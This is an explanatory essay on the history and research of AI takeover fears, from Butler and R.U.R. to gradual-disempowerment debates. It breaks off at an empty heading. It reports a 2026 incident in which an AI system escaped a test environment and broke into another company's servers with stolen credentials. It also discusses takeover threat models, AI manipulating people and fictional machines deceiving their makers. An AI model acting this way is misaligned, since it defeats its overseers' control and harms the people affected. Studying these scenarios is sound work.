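# Fears of AI takeover by force: a history of the idea that machines might seize the world, and what researchers make of it

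## What counts as a machine takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of most people, with or without violence. Writers have described versions of it since 1863, and it has been a stock plot in science fiction for about a century. Academic researchers now study it, and official reports discuss it. The versions differ so much that two people who both fear a takeover may have entirely different scenarios in mind.

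Films still supply much of the vocabulary. In July 2026 the Associated Press reporters Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr wrote a story that ABC News published as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). In the version carried by the Washington station WTOP, they explain "Skynet Day" as new shorthand for 22 July 2026, when alarm spread over an OpenAI system that had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, headlined the story *‘Skynet Day’* (2026). In Romania, HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* translated the phrase and traced it to people online. Editors in both countries evidently expected readers to know what Skynet was.

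Skynet is the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. In the films' backstory, the United States removes human decisions from its strategic defence and puts Skynet online on 4 August 1997. On 29 August the network becomes self-aware and, to preserve itself, attacks Russia so that Russia will strike back at the United States. Three billion people die, and the survivors fight a war against machines. The Associated Press story says this "is not at hand". The July incident involved stolen credentials and a company's servers, but no arsenal and no war. As in the film, a system acted outside the limits its makers had set. The name "Skynet" also suggests a self-aware mind with a motive, and a government that gave it control of nuclear weapons. Researchers have separate terms for most of these elements.

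### The basic terms

The definition of takeover given above is broad. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a narrower one, in which AI systems must actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He leaves out cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, and cases where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer shape what happens. Both definitions would cover AI systems that run a country's banks and power stations and permanently lock out their operators.

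The broad definition also has a hard case. People may willingly hand over one task after another, so no single step overrides anyone's will. The natural reading is that this becomes a takeover once most people want control back but cannot take it.

A *robot uprising* is a takeover in which machines with bodies or weapons openly fight their makers, as when the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* surround the factory that built them. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024) draws on work by Cave and Dihal that pairs the hope that military AI will bring dominance and security with the fear that it will turn against people.

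Official documents tend to use the term *loss of control* rather than *takeover*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the current International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This is broader than takeover in one respect, since a system can be out of control without controlling anybody. Control over AI systems is also different from control over everything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about even where it does not directly control the AI.

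*Disempowerment* means that people lose the ability to steer events, even if they stay alive. Bales splits it into three conditions:

- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Power over someone is not always of this kind. A basketball coach has it over a team that has agreed to be coached.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties.
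- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People might live comfortably in this condition, much as well-kept animals do.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths, so the definition covers a prosperous, peaceful world in which people could never again influence civilisation's course, but not a war that killed most people and left survivors able to rebuild.

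*Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

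A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A program that beats every human at only one game would not qualify. In many accounts, superintelligence arises through an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid growth in ability as AI systems design better AI systems.

Finally, a *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a particular danger would come about, not just a claim that "AI might kill us". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives one in its story of a "production web". Companies automate their management because automated rivals outpace them; the automated companies come to trade mostly with one another; their facilities become too necessary to switch off; and they use up land and water that people need. Writing down the steps is useful because critics can then challenge any one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that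 evidence for one step in a pathway does not establish the others.

### Four questions that separate the fears

Accounts of AI takeover differ on whether the machine must want anything, and on what wanting means. HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has something like a human motive. Bales requires only a system that selects actions because they promote some goal, as a chess program does within its game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires even less, defining the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. Some versions of the fear don't require wanting even in this sense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems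 or face competitors who delegate. In *active* loss of control, the system itself behaves in ways that evade or oppose human oversight.

Takeover scenarios also differ in whether machines use force. The robots at the factory gates do, but a system can be dangerous without it. The production web endangers human life without attacking anyone, at least until people try to shut it down. A system could also gain power lawfully, since Bales counts as power anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and his standard example is money.

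People can take part in a machine takeover by helping the machine or by directing it. Helping covers everything from building it carelessly to defending it in a legislature. When people direct the machine, it does what they intend, and they are the danger. Critch and Russell use similar questions to classify large-scale AI harms. They ask whether one identifiable group created the technology, and whether that group expected a major impact, expected harm, intended harm, or acted for a state. Their categories range from harm for which nobody in particular is accountable to deliberate use by governments in war or law enforcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a simpler distinction. Someone may instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be better, or a misaligned system may do so without being told to. The report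 calls the second case the more common concern.

A machine takeover could be sudden or gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts *decisive* loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, with the *accumulative* kind, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) divides the research literature the same way, placing Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joseph Carlsmith among those who describe sudden seizures of control, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jan Kulveit among those who describe gradual ones. The distinction is less sharp than it seems, because an accumulative process can end abruptly.

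*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives another list, whose dimensions include whether one agent or many are involved. This distinction matters a good deal for designing safeguards, but it is less useful for telling the historical forms of the fear apart, since most of them have both single-agent and many-agent versions.

### Five forms of the fear, and the sceptical view

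Dating a fear is partly a matter of judgement, and the dates below mark well-known early statements that may not be the first. The earliest date is fairly secure. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) shows that people began to discuss self-reproducing, evolving machines within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and Samuel Butler's newspaper letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in New Zealand in June 1863. Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, but audiences first saw it in 1921, which is why chronologies such as pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought* give the later year. In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), designers leave their killer robots to manufacture and improve themselves in the middle of a war.

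The fear that a machine would seek power as a means to its goals developed in stages. Critch and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the worry, in 1960, that the purpose people put into a machine might not match what they actually prefer. The further idea that almost any purpose would give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources is usually traced to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008. Bales cites a 2023 survey of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for the fear that people will use AI to seize power, though fiction probably raised that fear before the research literature did.

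Sceptics think the whole fear is mistaken. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng famously compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) describes Skynet as Frankenstein's monster with neural networks instead of electricity. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggests that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing the values of start-up founders to it.

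| View | Does the machine want anything? | Is force used? | Do people help or direct it? | How fast? | Early well-known statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet displacement | It need not | No | They help: they build, buy and tend the machines | Years to generations | Butler, 1863 |
| Robot revolt | Yes, often freedom or revenge | Yes, openly | They help unwittingly, by making the robots more capable or more human | Sudden, after a long build-up | Čapek, 1920 |
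| Machines in command of weapons | In some versions, its own survival | Yes | They hand over the weapons on purpose | Fast: 25 days in Skynet's case | Dick, 1953 |
| Power as a means to a goal | Yes, but almost any goal will do | Only if force serves the goal | They build it without intending the result | Disputed: sudden or gradual | Wiener, 1960; Omohundro, 2008 |
| People seize power with machines | No, it obeys | Yes, or the threat of it | They direct it | As fast as a coup, or slower | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 |
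| Sceptical view | No; people project their own motives onto it | Only by people | People remain responsible throughout | It does not happen | Ng, 2015 |

In the table's "Power as a means to a goal" row, the machine does want power, but only because power helps it achieve something else. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the claim as one about dangerous behaviour "in pursuit of their goals", which does not require machines to hate humanity. "People seize power with machines" is strictly not an AI takeover on either definition above, because people end up in charge. The table includes it because most of humanity would still lose power, and because the machines involved may look exactly like those of a robot revolt.

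### Takeover in the military sense

Talk of machines seizing the world "by force" conflates machines that fight, machines that command, and machines that gain control of human forces.

An *autonomous weapon* is a machine that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the arrival of such weapons before people have agreed on rules for them. Many military AI systems do not meet this definition. The Associated Press describes one Israeli system, Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that analysts and senior officers then examine targets independently. Even if a government fielded thousands of fully autonomous weapons, this would not be a takeover as long as the government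 kept complete authority over them, though it might be wrong for other reasons.

A machine that commands takes the place of the general or the president. The most serious case is *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. The crews who carry out the machine's orders might all be human. In the *Terminator* films, the cyborg fights and Skynet commands, and Skynet's rule begins with a government decision about who may give orders.

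An AI system could gain control of human forces without a robot or a command post. It might forge orders, pay or blackmail officers, take over weapons through their software, or persuade people. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the most damaging individuals in history did their harm with words rather than physical strength. This fits what Bales calls "power over", in which one party gets another to do what it otherwise would not. Skynet's opening move is partly of this kind, since the missiles that fall on the United States are launched by Russians who take no orders from Skynet.

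## Machines displace people without a fight

In the oldest version of the fear, machines take over without a battle. Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. He argued that people were already building the machines that would succeed them as rulers of the earth.

### Butler's argument

Butler begins by comparing a simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, to show how far machines have advanced while animals and plants have barely changed. He argues that usefulness to people determines which machines last, much as natural selection determines which forms of life do. People therefore do the selecting, and they keep choosing machines with more power and better self-regulation. Butler expects self-regulation to become for machines what intellect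 has been for humans.

People also feed, nurse and breed the machines. Butler jokes that his contemporaries would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", but engines can multiply without one as long as people keep building them. Every year more people spend their working lives looking after machinery, and he concludes that the machines will eventually be supreme.

In the letter, Butler moves quickly from tending machines to depending on them. He explained this step more fully in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel that includes a treatise on machines by a scholar of an imaginary country. To the objection that machines have no reproductive system, the scholar replies that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody denies that it has one. He adds that if people lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He argues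 that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master" because people who can't survive without machines have to keep tending them.

In the letter, people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably live better than before. Butler expected machines to treat us kindly because they would need us to build and repair them, but he said this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help.

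The only war he proposes is one that people start. He ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The people of Erewhon did fight such a war. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" killed each other in a civil war that reportedly halved the population, and the Erewhonians then destroyed all the inventions of the previous 271 years.

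It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. The letter is plainly playful, but in the preface to the novel's second edition he denied that he had been mocking Darwin. The argument is also incomplete, because a farmer may spend his life tending wheat without being ruled by it in any meaningful sense. Machines would rule the people who tend them only if they also made decisions that people once made. Even so, the argument lasted, and Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control.

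### Obedient machines and welcome heirs

Later writers imagined specific ways this could happen. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells where a Machine meets every need, and they die when it breaks down because nobody remembers how to repair it. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), loyal machines fight for humanity against invaders from space and inherit its place only because the invaders kill everyone. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They obey this badly chosen instruction perfectly, and end human freedom by forbidding anything risky. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers that run the world economy arrange small failures so that their human opponents lose their positions, and nobody can check whether the computers are right that humanity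 needs them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would displace humans, and he welcomed it. He argued that humanity's knowledge and culture are what matter, and that DNA is only one possible carrier of them. He saw machines that carry our culture further as our children, and parents don't usually regard it as a defeat when their children outgrow them. The comparison works only if the machines care about some of the things humans cared about. Later writers on displacement doubt that this will happen by default.

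### Systems that stop needing people

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the fear a modern form in the first part of his essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Machine learning favours the first kind because it improves a system by trial and error against a score. A police force might use such systems to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who report feeling safe. At first the best way to do both is to prevent crime. As the systems improve, hiding failures and discouraging complaints may work better. The same problem arises when companies pursue profit and when legislators try to appear to be solving problems.

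People will notice some of these failures and write better measures, which helps for a while. Christiano worries that human reasoning eventually cannot compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, and that society then pursues numbers that no longer track anything people want. The systems in this part of the essay don't need to seek power, though some in the second part do. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

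In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on people's loss of leverage rather than on bad measures. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to miss because every society so far has needed people in this way.

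The economy depends heavily on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. If AI systems can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, workers will have no other tasks to move to, and most households will lose their income from wages. A single firm cannot easily avoid replacing people, since competitors with less human oversight will make decisions faster. Firms and students who expect machines to acquire a skill soon will stop investing in it, which speeds up the process and leaves fewer skilled people to turn to later.

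Wages may give people little warning that machines are about to displace them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse before automation is complete.

The argument about the state draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. The nearest existing test is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing ordinary citizens much. Such states tend to be less accountable to their people, but this evidence is only suggestive. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, though it had strong democratic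 institutions before it found oil. Institutions built while a state depends on its people may outlast that dependence, but no one knows for how long.

### A worked example

An invented country shows how the parts connect. It has a port, an elected government and a conscript army.

A freight company lets AI systems choose its routes, suppliers and staff. Its costs fall, its rivals copy it or close, and other industries follow. Wages for the remaining human tasks rise for some years and then drop sharply. Households buy less, and firms increasingly sell to other automated firms, but total output is still growing and nobody has broken a law.

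The finance ministry now collects little from wages or household spending, so it taxes the automated firms and pays every citizen an allowance. This works for a time. But the government's revenue now depends on data centres and power stations, no longer on a healthy, educated workforce, and a strike by citizens would barely reduce it. When the budget is tight, spending on schools brings the treasury no return, and the firms that pay most of the taxes have lobbyists to press their own interests.

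The army changes for a different reason. A neighbouring state has replaced most of its soldiers with autonomous units, and the country's own generals warn that conscripts can't match them. Once the country follows, the government no longer needs its young people for defence. It also loses a restraint on its power, because some soldiers might have refused an order to fire on a crowd from their own towns. A ruler could want machines that obey every order for this reason, but in the example nobody planned it.

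Elections continue, but ministers rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, and few voters can follow the result. Citizens can vote against the government if the allowance falls, but they have nothing left to withhold from it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes for such a country. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps more comfortably than today, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In *absolute disempowerment*, automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces the same path from displaced labour to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how AI enters society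 and ensuring that people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why culture may not resist all this. Ideas used to need people to sustain and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas would remove this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the case shows only that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

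This reverses Butler's reasoning. He expected kindness because machines would need people. The modern authors expect trouble because institutions will stop needing them.

### Would owners correct the drift?

Much of the published debate is about whether anyone would step in. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that wages may disappear but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems cannot own property, all income goes to human owners. If they can earn wages, competition between easily copied workers should push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and the state can tax whatever is left. On this account, a few people become extremely rich and most lose their influence, which would be very bad but would still leave power with humans.

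Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People who live on dividends or allowances therefore rely on the state's goodwill in a way that workers do not. Another participant in the exchange said that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. People who own assets at the start of a technical upheaval may also lose their position by the end of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Davidson answered that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now.

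Davidson gives good reasons to think that some owners would keep their wealth, but the replies show why an ordinary citizen with a small portfolio probably shouldn't count on keeping theirs.

Kulveit also offered the British monarchy as an example of nominal control. Officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or what they spend it on. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power gradually and quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to overrule Parliament. The commenter argued that, by this analogy, AI systems would overthrow some governments violently and the rest would then give way. The objection is fair, and it makes the monarchy a poor analogy for a peaceful process.

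### Would voters or leaders?

Voters could demand limits on automation or a share of its profits. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures, including taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect most of them to be stopgaps. Each one reduces output somewhat, so whoever evades it gains an advantage, and a country that acts alone falls behind others. Redistribution addresses the economic problem but makes citizens dependent on the state just when the state has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

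Davidson expects leaders to do better, out of self-interest. He estimates that dozens of people control the few states and companies that lead in AI. These people want to keep their power, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes institutions, because the person nominally in charge is often closer to being the institution's servant. He also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. Officials could end up merely approving the systems' decisions if the systems serve the state as such, but a republic becomes a dictatorship if they serve the president personally. Davidson asks in reply why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

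Another coauthor suggested that leaders might foresee this displacement and accept it. A leader could take a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system act without restriction afterwards. Anyone who refuses such a deal has to compete with those who accept. Even leaders who prefer to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

### Would aligned AI advisers?

Davidson's case depends heavily on advice from AI. If researchers have solved alignment, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable assistants that warn them when they are about to lose control. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that *corrigibility*, roughly accepting correction from people, would solve.

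One of the paper's defenders grants that truthful advisers might be enough, but asks why political leaders today so regularly appoint or listen to bad ones. Kulveit adds that even a good adviser may not be free to help. He imagines an assistant that confirms the country is heading for disempowerment and says only massive government reform would prevent it. The assistant then explains that it can't lawfully advise anyone on destabilising the government, and offers mental health tips instead.

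One defender reduced the disagreement to a simple thought experiment. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicts that Team A will survive but its people will no longer hold power. A critic replied that Team B's AI could compete in exactly the same way and still let its people decide what to do with whatever it won.

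The answer depends on how much keeping people in charge holds B back. If people must understand and approve each decision, B is slow and probably loses. If they only choose the long-run purpose and trust the system with the rest, B gives up very little, provided the trust is justified. Nobody has measured this effect for systems of this kind. The critics' case is good if alignment is solved, but the paper's defenders don't think competing firms will wait for that, or for the expensive checks needed to confirm it.

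Davidson considers AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and doubts that this state would last. He argues that millions of AIs doing research, and thinking over a hundred times faster than people, should either fix the remaining faults or turn out to be sabotaging the work. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues quote a more pessimistic personal estimate from 2024, in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

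Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the scenario he doubted. In it, about twenty leading companies compete for customers who prefer flattering systems to truthful ones. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and dismiss warnings as attacks on their status. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

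### Would people notice in time?

A slow danger should leave time to respond, and Davidson suggests postponing much of the work until the problem is easier to see. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the paper, made the related point that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes weigh consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how people could run out of time to act. Once they have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from dismantling it. By then, machines are doing almost everything in the world, and they do not want the changes reversed. He has also said that the time people have to act might look brief to an onlooker. If wages keep rising until late in the process, the public may not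 be alarmed until most of that time has passed.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out society's reaction. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process down. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, and countries to move at different speeds. An early reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a related complaint, asking for more concrete scenarios and more evidence for the paper's empirical claims.

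The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why surveillance and automated policing might defeat it. But the criticism still weakens any claim that the drift would be smooth. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Displacement would then involve a fight started by people, as in *Erewhon*.

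## Machines revolt against their makers: from R.U.R. to The Terminator

The best-known robot revolt, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, begins when American workers rise up and smash the robots that are replacing them. People give the robots guns to use against the workers, governments turn robots into soldiers, and the robots eventually kill almost everyone. The play, which appeared in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923, introduced the word *robot*, and writers reused its plot for decades.

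### How workers become soldiers

Čapek's robots are made of artificial living tissue, and visitors mistake them for people. A company on a remote island sells them for 150 dollars each. One robot does the work of two and a half men and costs less than a cent an hour to run, so any factory that refuses to buy them will go bankrupt. Harry Domin, the general manager, admits the robots will put every worker in the world out of a job. He expects goods to become almost free within ten years, so nobody will need a job.

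The first robots in R.U.R. want nothing. When a visitor, Helena Glory, asks a robot typist what would happen if the staff cut her open, the typist answers that she would cease to move. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers regard this as a mechanical fault and send the robot to be crushed. Dr Gall, a company scientist, is giving the robots pain nerves because they often damage themselves in machinery without noticing.

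Ten years later Helena has married Domin, and robots are fighting in wars all over the world. Newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in one occupied territory, and that robot infantry in Madrid has fired on a crowd, leaving 9,000 dead or wounded. Helena assumes that the soldiers in the first case were following their commander's orders, so these massacres seem to be the work of obedient robots. Domin calls the wars passing troubles. Governments keep ordering more robots to strengthen their armies, and he ships them without knowing how their buyers will use them.

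The revolt begins in the French port of Le Havre, where robot workers, sailors and soldiers form an organisation. They seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and their manifesto orders them to kill every human being, spare the factories and mines, and then go back to work. The managers on the island hear rumours but relax when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, which they take as proof that people still run the world. But robots also keep to the timetable, and the boat carries only copies of the manifesto. The robots then board a gunboat that Domin had ordered six months earlier as a precaution and point its guns at his house.

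Inside the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human. Helena had asked him to, because she hoped robots who resembled people would not hate them. The business manager, Busman, replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of robots, which depended on customer demand. Gall blames Europe for teaching them to fight. Alquist, the company's builder, blames everyone in the room, including himself.

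Čapek lets the characters disagree, and each has a point. Gall's changes explain why some robots wanted to rebel. To win, the robots also needed numbers, military training and weapons, all of which the company's customers had supplied for ordinary commercial and political reasons.

The robots' victory is also a blunder, because Helena has burned the only copies of the formula for making robots, and the surviving robots will wear out within twenty years. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to reproduce. Čapek's robots have that need but kill people anyway. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands, but he does not know the formula. Their leader, Radius, tells him that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and advises him to read history. The play ends hopefully, with two robots falling in love.

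The first English translation shortened this story. Jonathan Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, criticises it for leaving out whole characters, including Damon, a key leader of the revolt who has himself dissected in the hope that Alquist will discover how robots are made.

### Čapek's sources and his times

The story has an obvious ancestor in Prague's golem, a clay figure of Jewish legend that a rabbi brings to life as a servant and protector. In some versions it runs amok. According to the Czech Center, Čapek called the robot a golem in modern form in a 1935 interview. John Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, finds that the play also draws substantially on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), where the conflict between maker and creature also ends in bloodshed. Victor Frankenstein refuses to give his creature a mate because he fears that their descendants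 would threaten the human race.

Čapek's main addition was mass production. The golem and Frankenstein's creature are each alone, and one determined person might stop either. Domin's office ships 15,000 robots to Hamburg in a single order. A political revolt needs numbers, and Čapek also gave his robots the grievances and language of a labour movement. Their name comes from *robota*, the work that serfs owed their lords. In *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Anna Parker notes that Bohemia abolished serfdom only in 1848, within living memory of the play's first audience. Industrial workers had a newer complaint. The American engineer Frederick Taylor had divided factory work into small, repetitive tasks, which critics feared would turn people into machines.

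The First World War had ended two years before Čapek published R.U.R. Parker counts 150,000 Czech soldiers dead and 200,000 maimed. Čapek's robot infantry are soldiers like Karel Vaněk, whose 1915 diary she quotes. Vaněk was going off to destroy an enemy he did not hate, and he called himself a small cog in a machine called the state.

The war also explains Domin's plan for preventing another revolt. He wants to build a factory in every country and make "National Robots" of different colours and languages. He expects that, with a little encouragement, they will hate each other for ages and people will be safe. An audience in 1921 probably recognised the method, because in 1914 most of Europe's socialist parties had supported their own governments' wars despite years of promises that workers would stand together. Czechs had also fought on both sides of the war.

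When critics in London concentrated on the robots, Čapek objected that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He objected more strongly in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, a newspaper column of June 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. His own robots, he wrote, came from chemistry and resembled living matter. He thought it absurd that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and he refused any responsibility for the idea. But the mechanical version was already dominant by then. A New York production of 1929 had dressed the robots in metal breastplates and riveted helmets.

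### Asimov's protest

By the time Isaac Asimov began writing about robots in 1939, the murderous robot was a cliché of American science fiction magazines, and it annoyed him. He later named the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex". In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that people protect themselves from their own tools. They put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires, so engineers who built robots would give them safeguards too. His own safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942):

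1. A robot must not injure a person, or allow a person to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order settles conflicts between the laws. It also rules out using robots as soldiers, the fatal step in *R.U.R.*, since a robot that cannot injure a person is useless in combat.

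Asimov got most of his plots from the ways such rules could go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance, while the men who need the selenium are running out of time. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), managers weaken the First Law because robots keep pulling scientists away from mild radiation. An angry scientist tells one of the altered robots to get lost, and it hides among dozens of identical-looking machines and deceives the people searching for it.

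In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a roboticist plans warships controlled by robot brains that do not know there are people on the ships and planets they attack. The First Law stops a robot only from doing harm it recognises, so these robots could kill without disobeying it. The economic computers in "The Evitable Conflict" also obey the First Law, and conclude that protecting humanity means running its affairs.

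Asimov's Laws succeeded as a protest against lazy plots, but they are much weaker as engineering. He never defined "harm" in a way that a machine could apply to every case, and his stories depend on that difficulty. AI developers today can write similar rules, but they cannot guarantee that a trained system will follow them.

### Weapons that outlast their orders

After 1945, the dangerous machines in fiction were increasingly built as weapons. Philip K. Dick set "Second Variety" (1953) near the end of a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and a Western alliance. The alliance has released small burrowing robots, called claws, that kill anyone without a protective wrist tab. Automatic underground factories build and improve the claws without supervision, and eventually produce robots that look like people. One model looks like a wounded soldier, and another like a small boy with a teddy bear.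 Soldiers take them into their bunkers out of pity, and the robots kill them. The survivors know there is another model, the second variety, but don't know what it looks like, so they begin to suspect and kill one another.

Dick's robots are only getting better at the job people gave them, not rebelling. They are not loyal to one another either, and at the end the hero notices that one model carries a bomb designed to destroy the others.

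Fred Saberhagen took the idea of a weapon without an off switch further in his Berserker stories, which began in 1963. The berserkers are enormous automatic warships, built by a species to exterminate its enemy in an ancient war. They destroyed both sides and have crossed the galaxy ever since, still obeying an order to wipe out life. No one is left to cancel it. Some people help the machines in return for survival, and the berserkers call them "goodlife".

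### Computers in command

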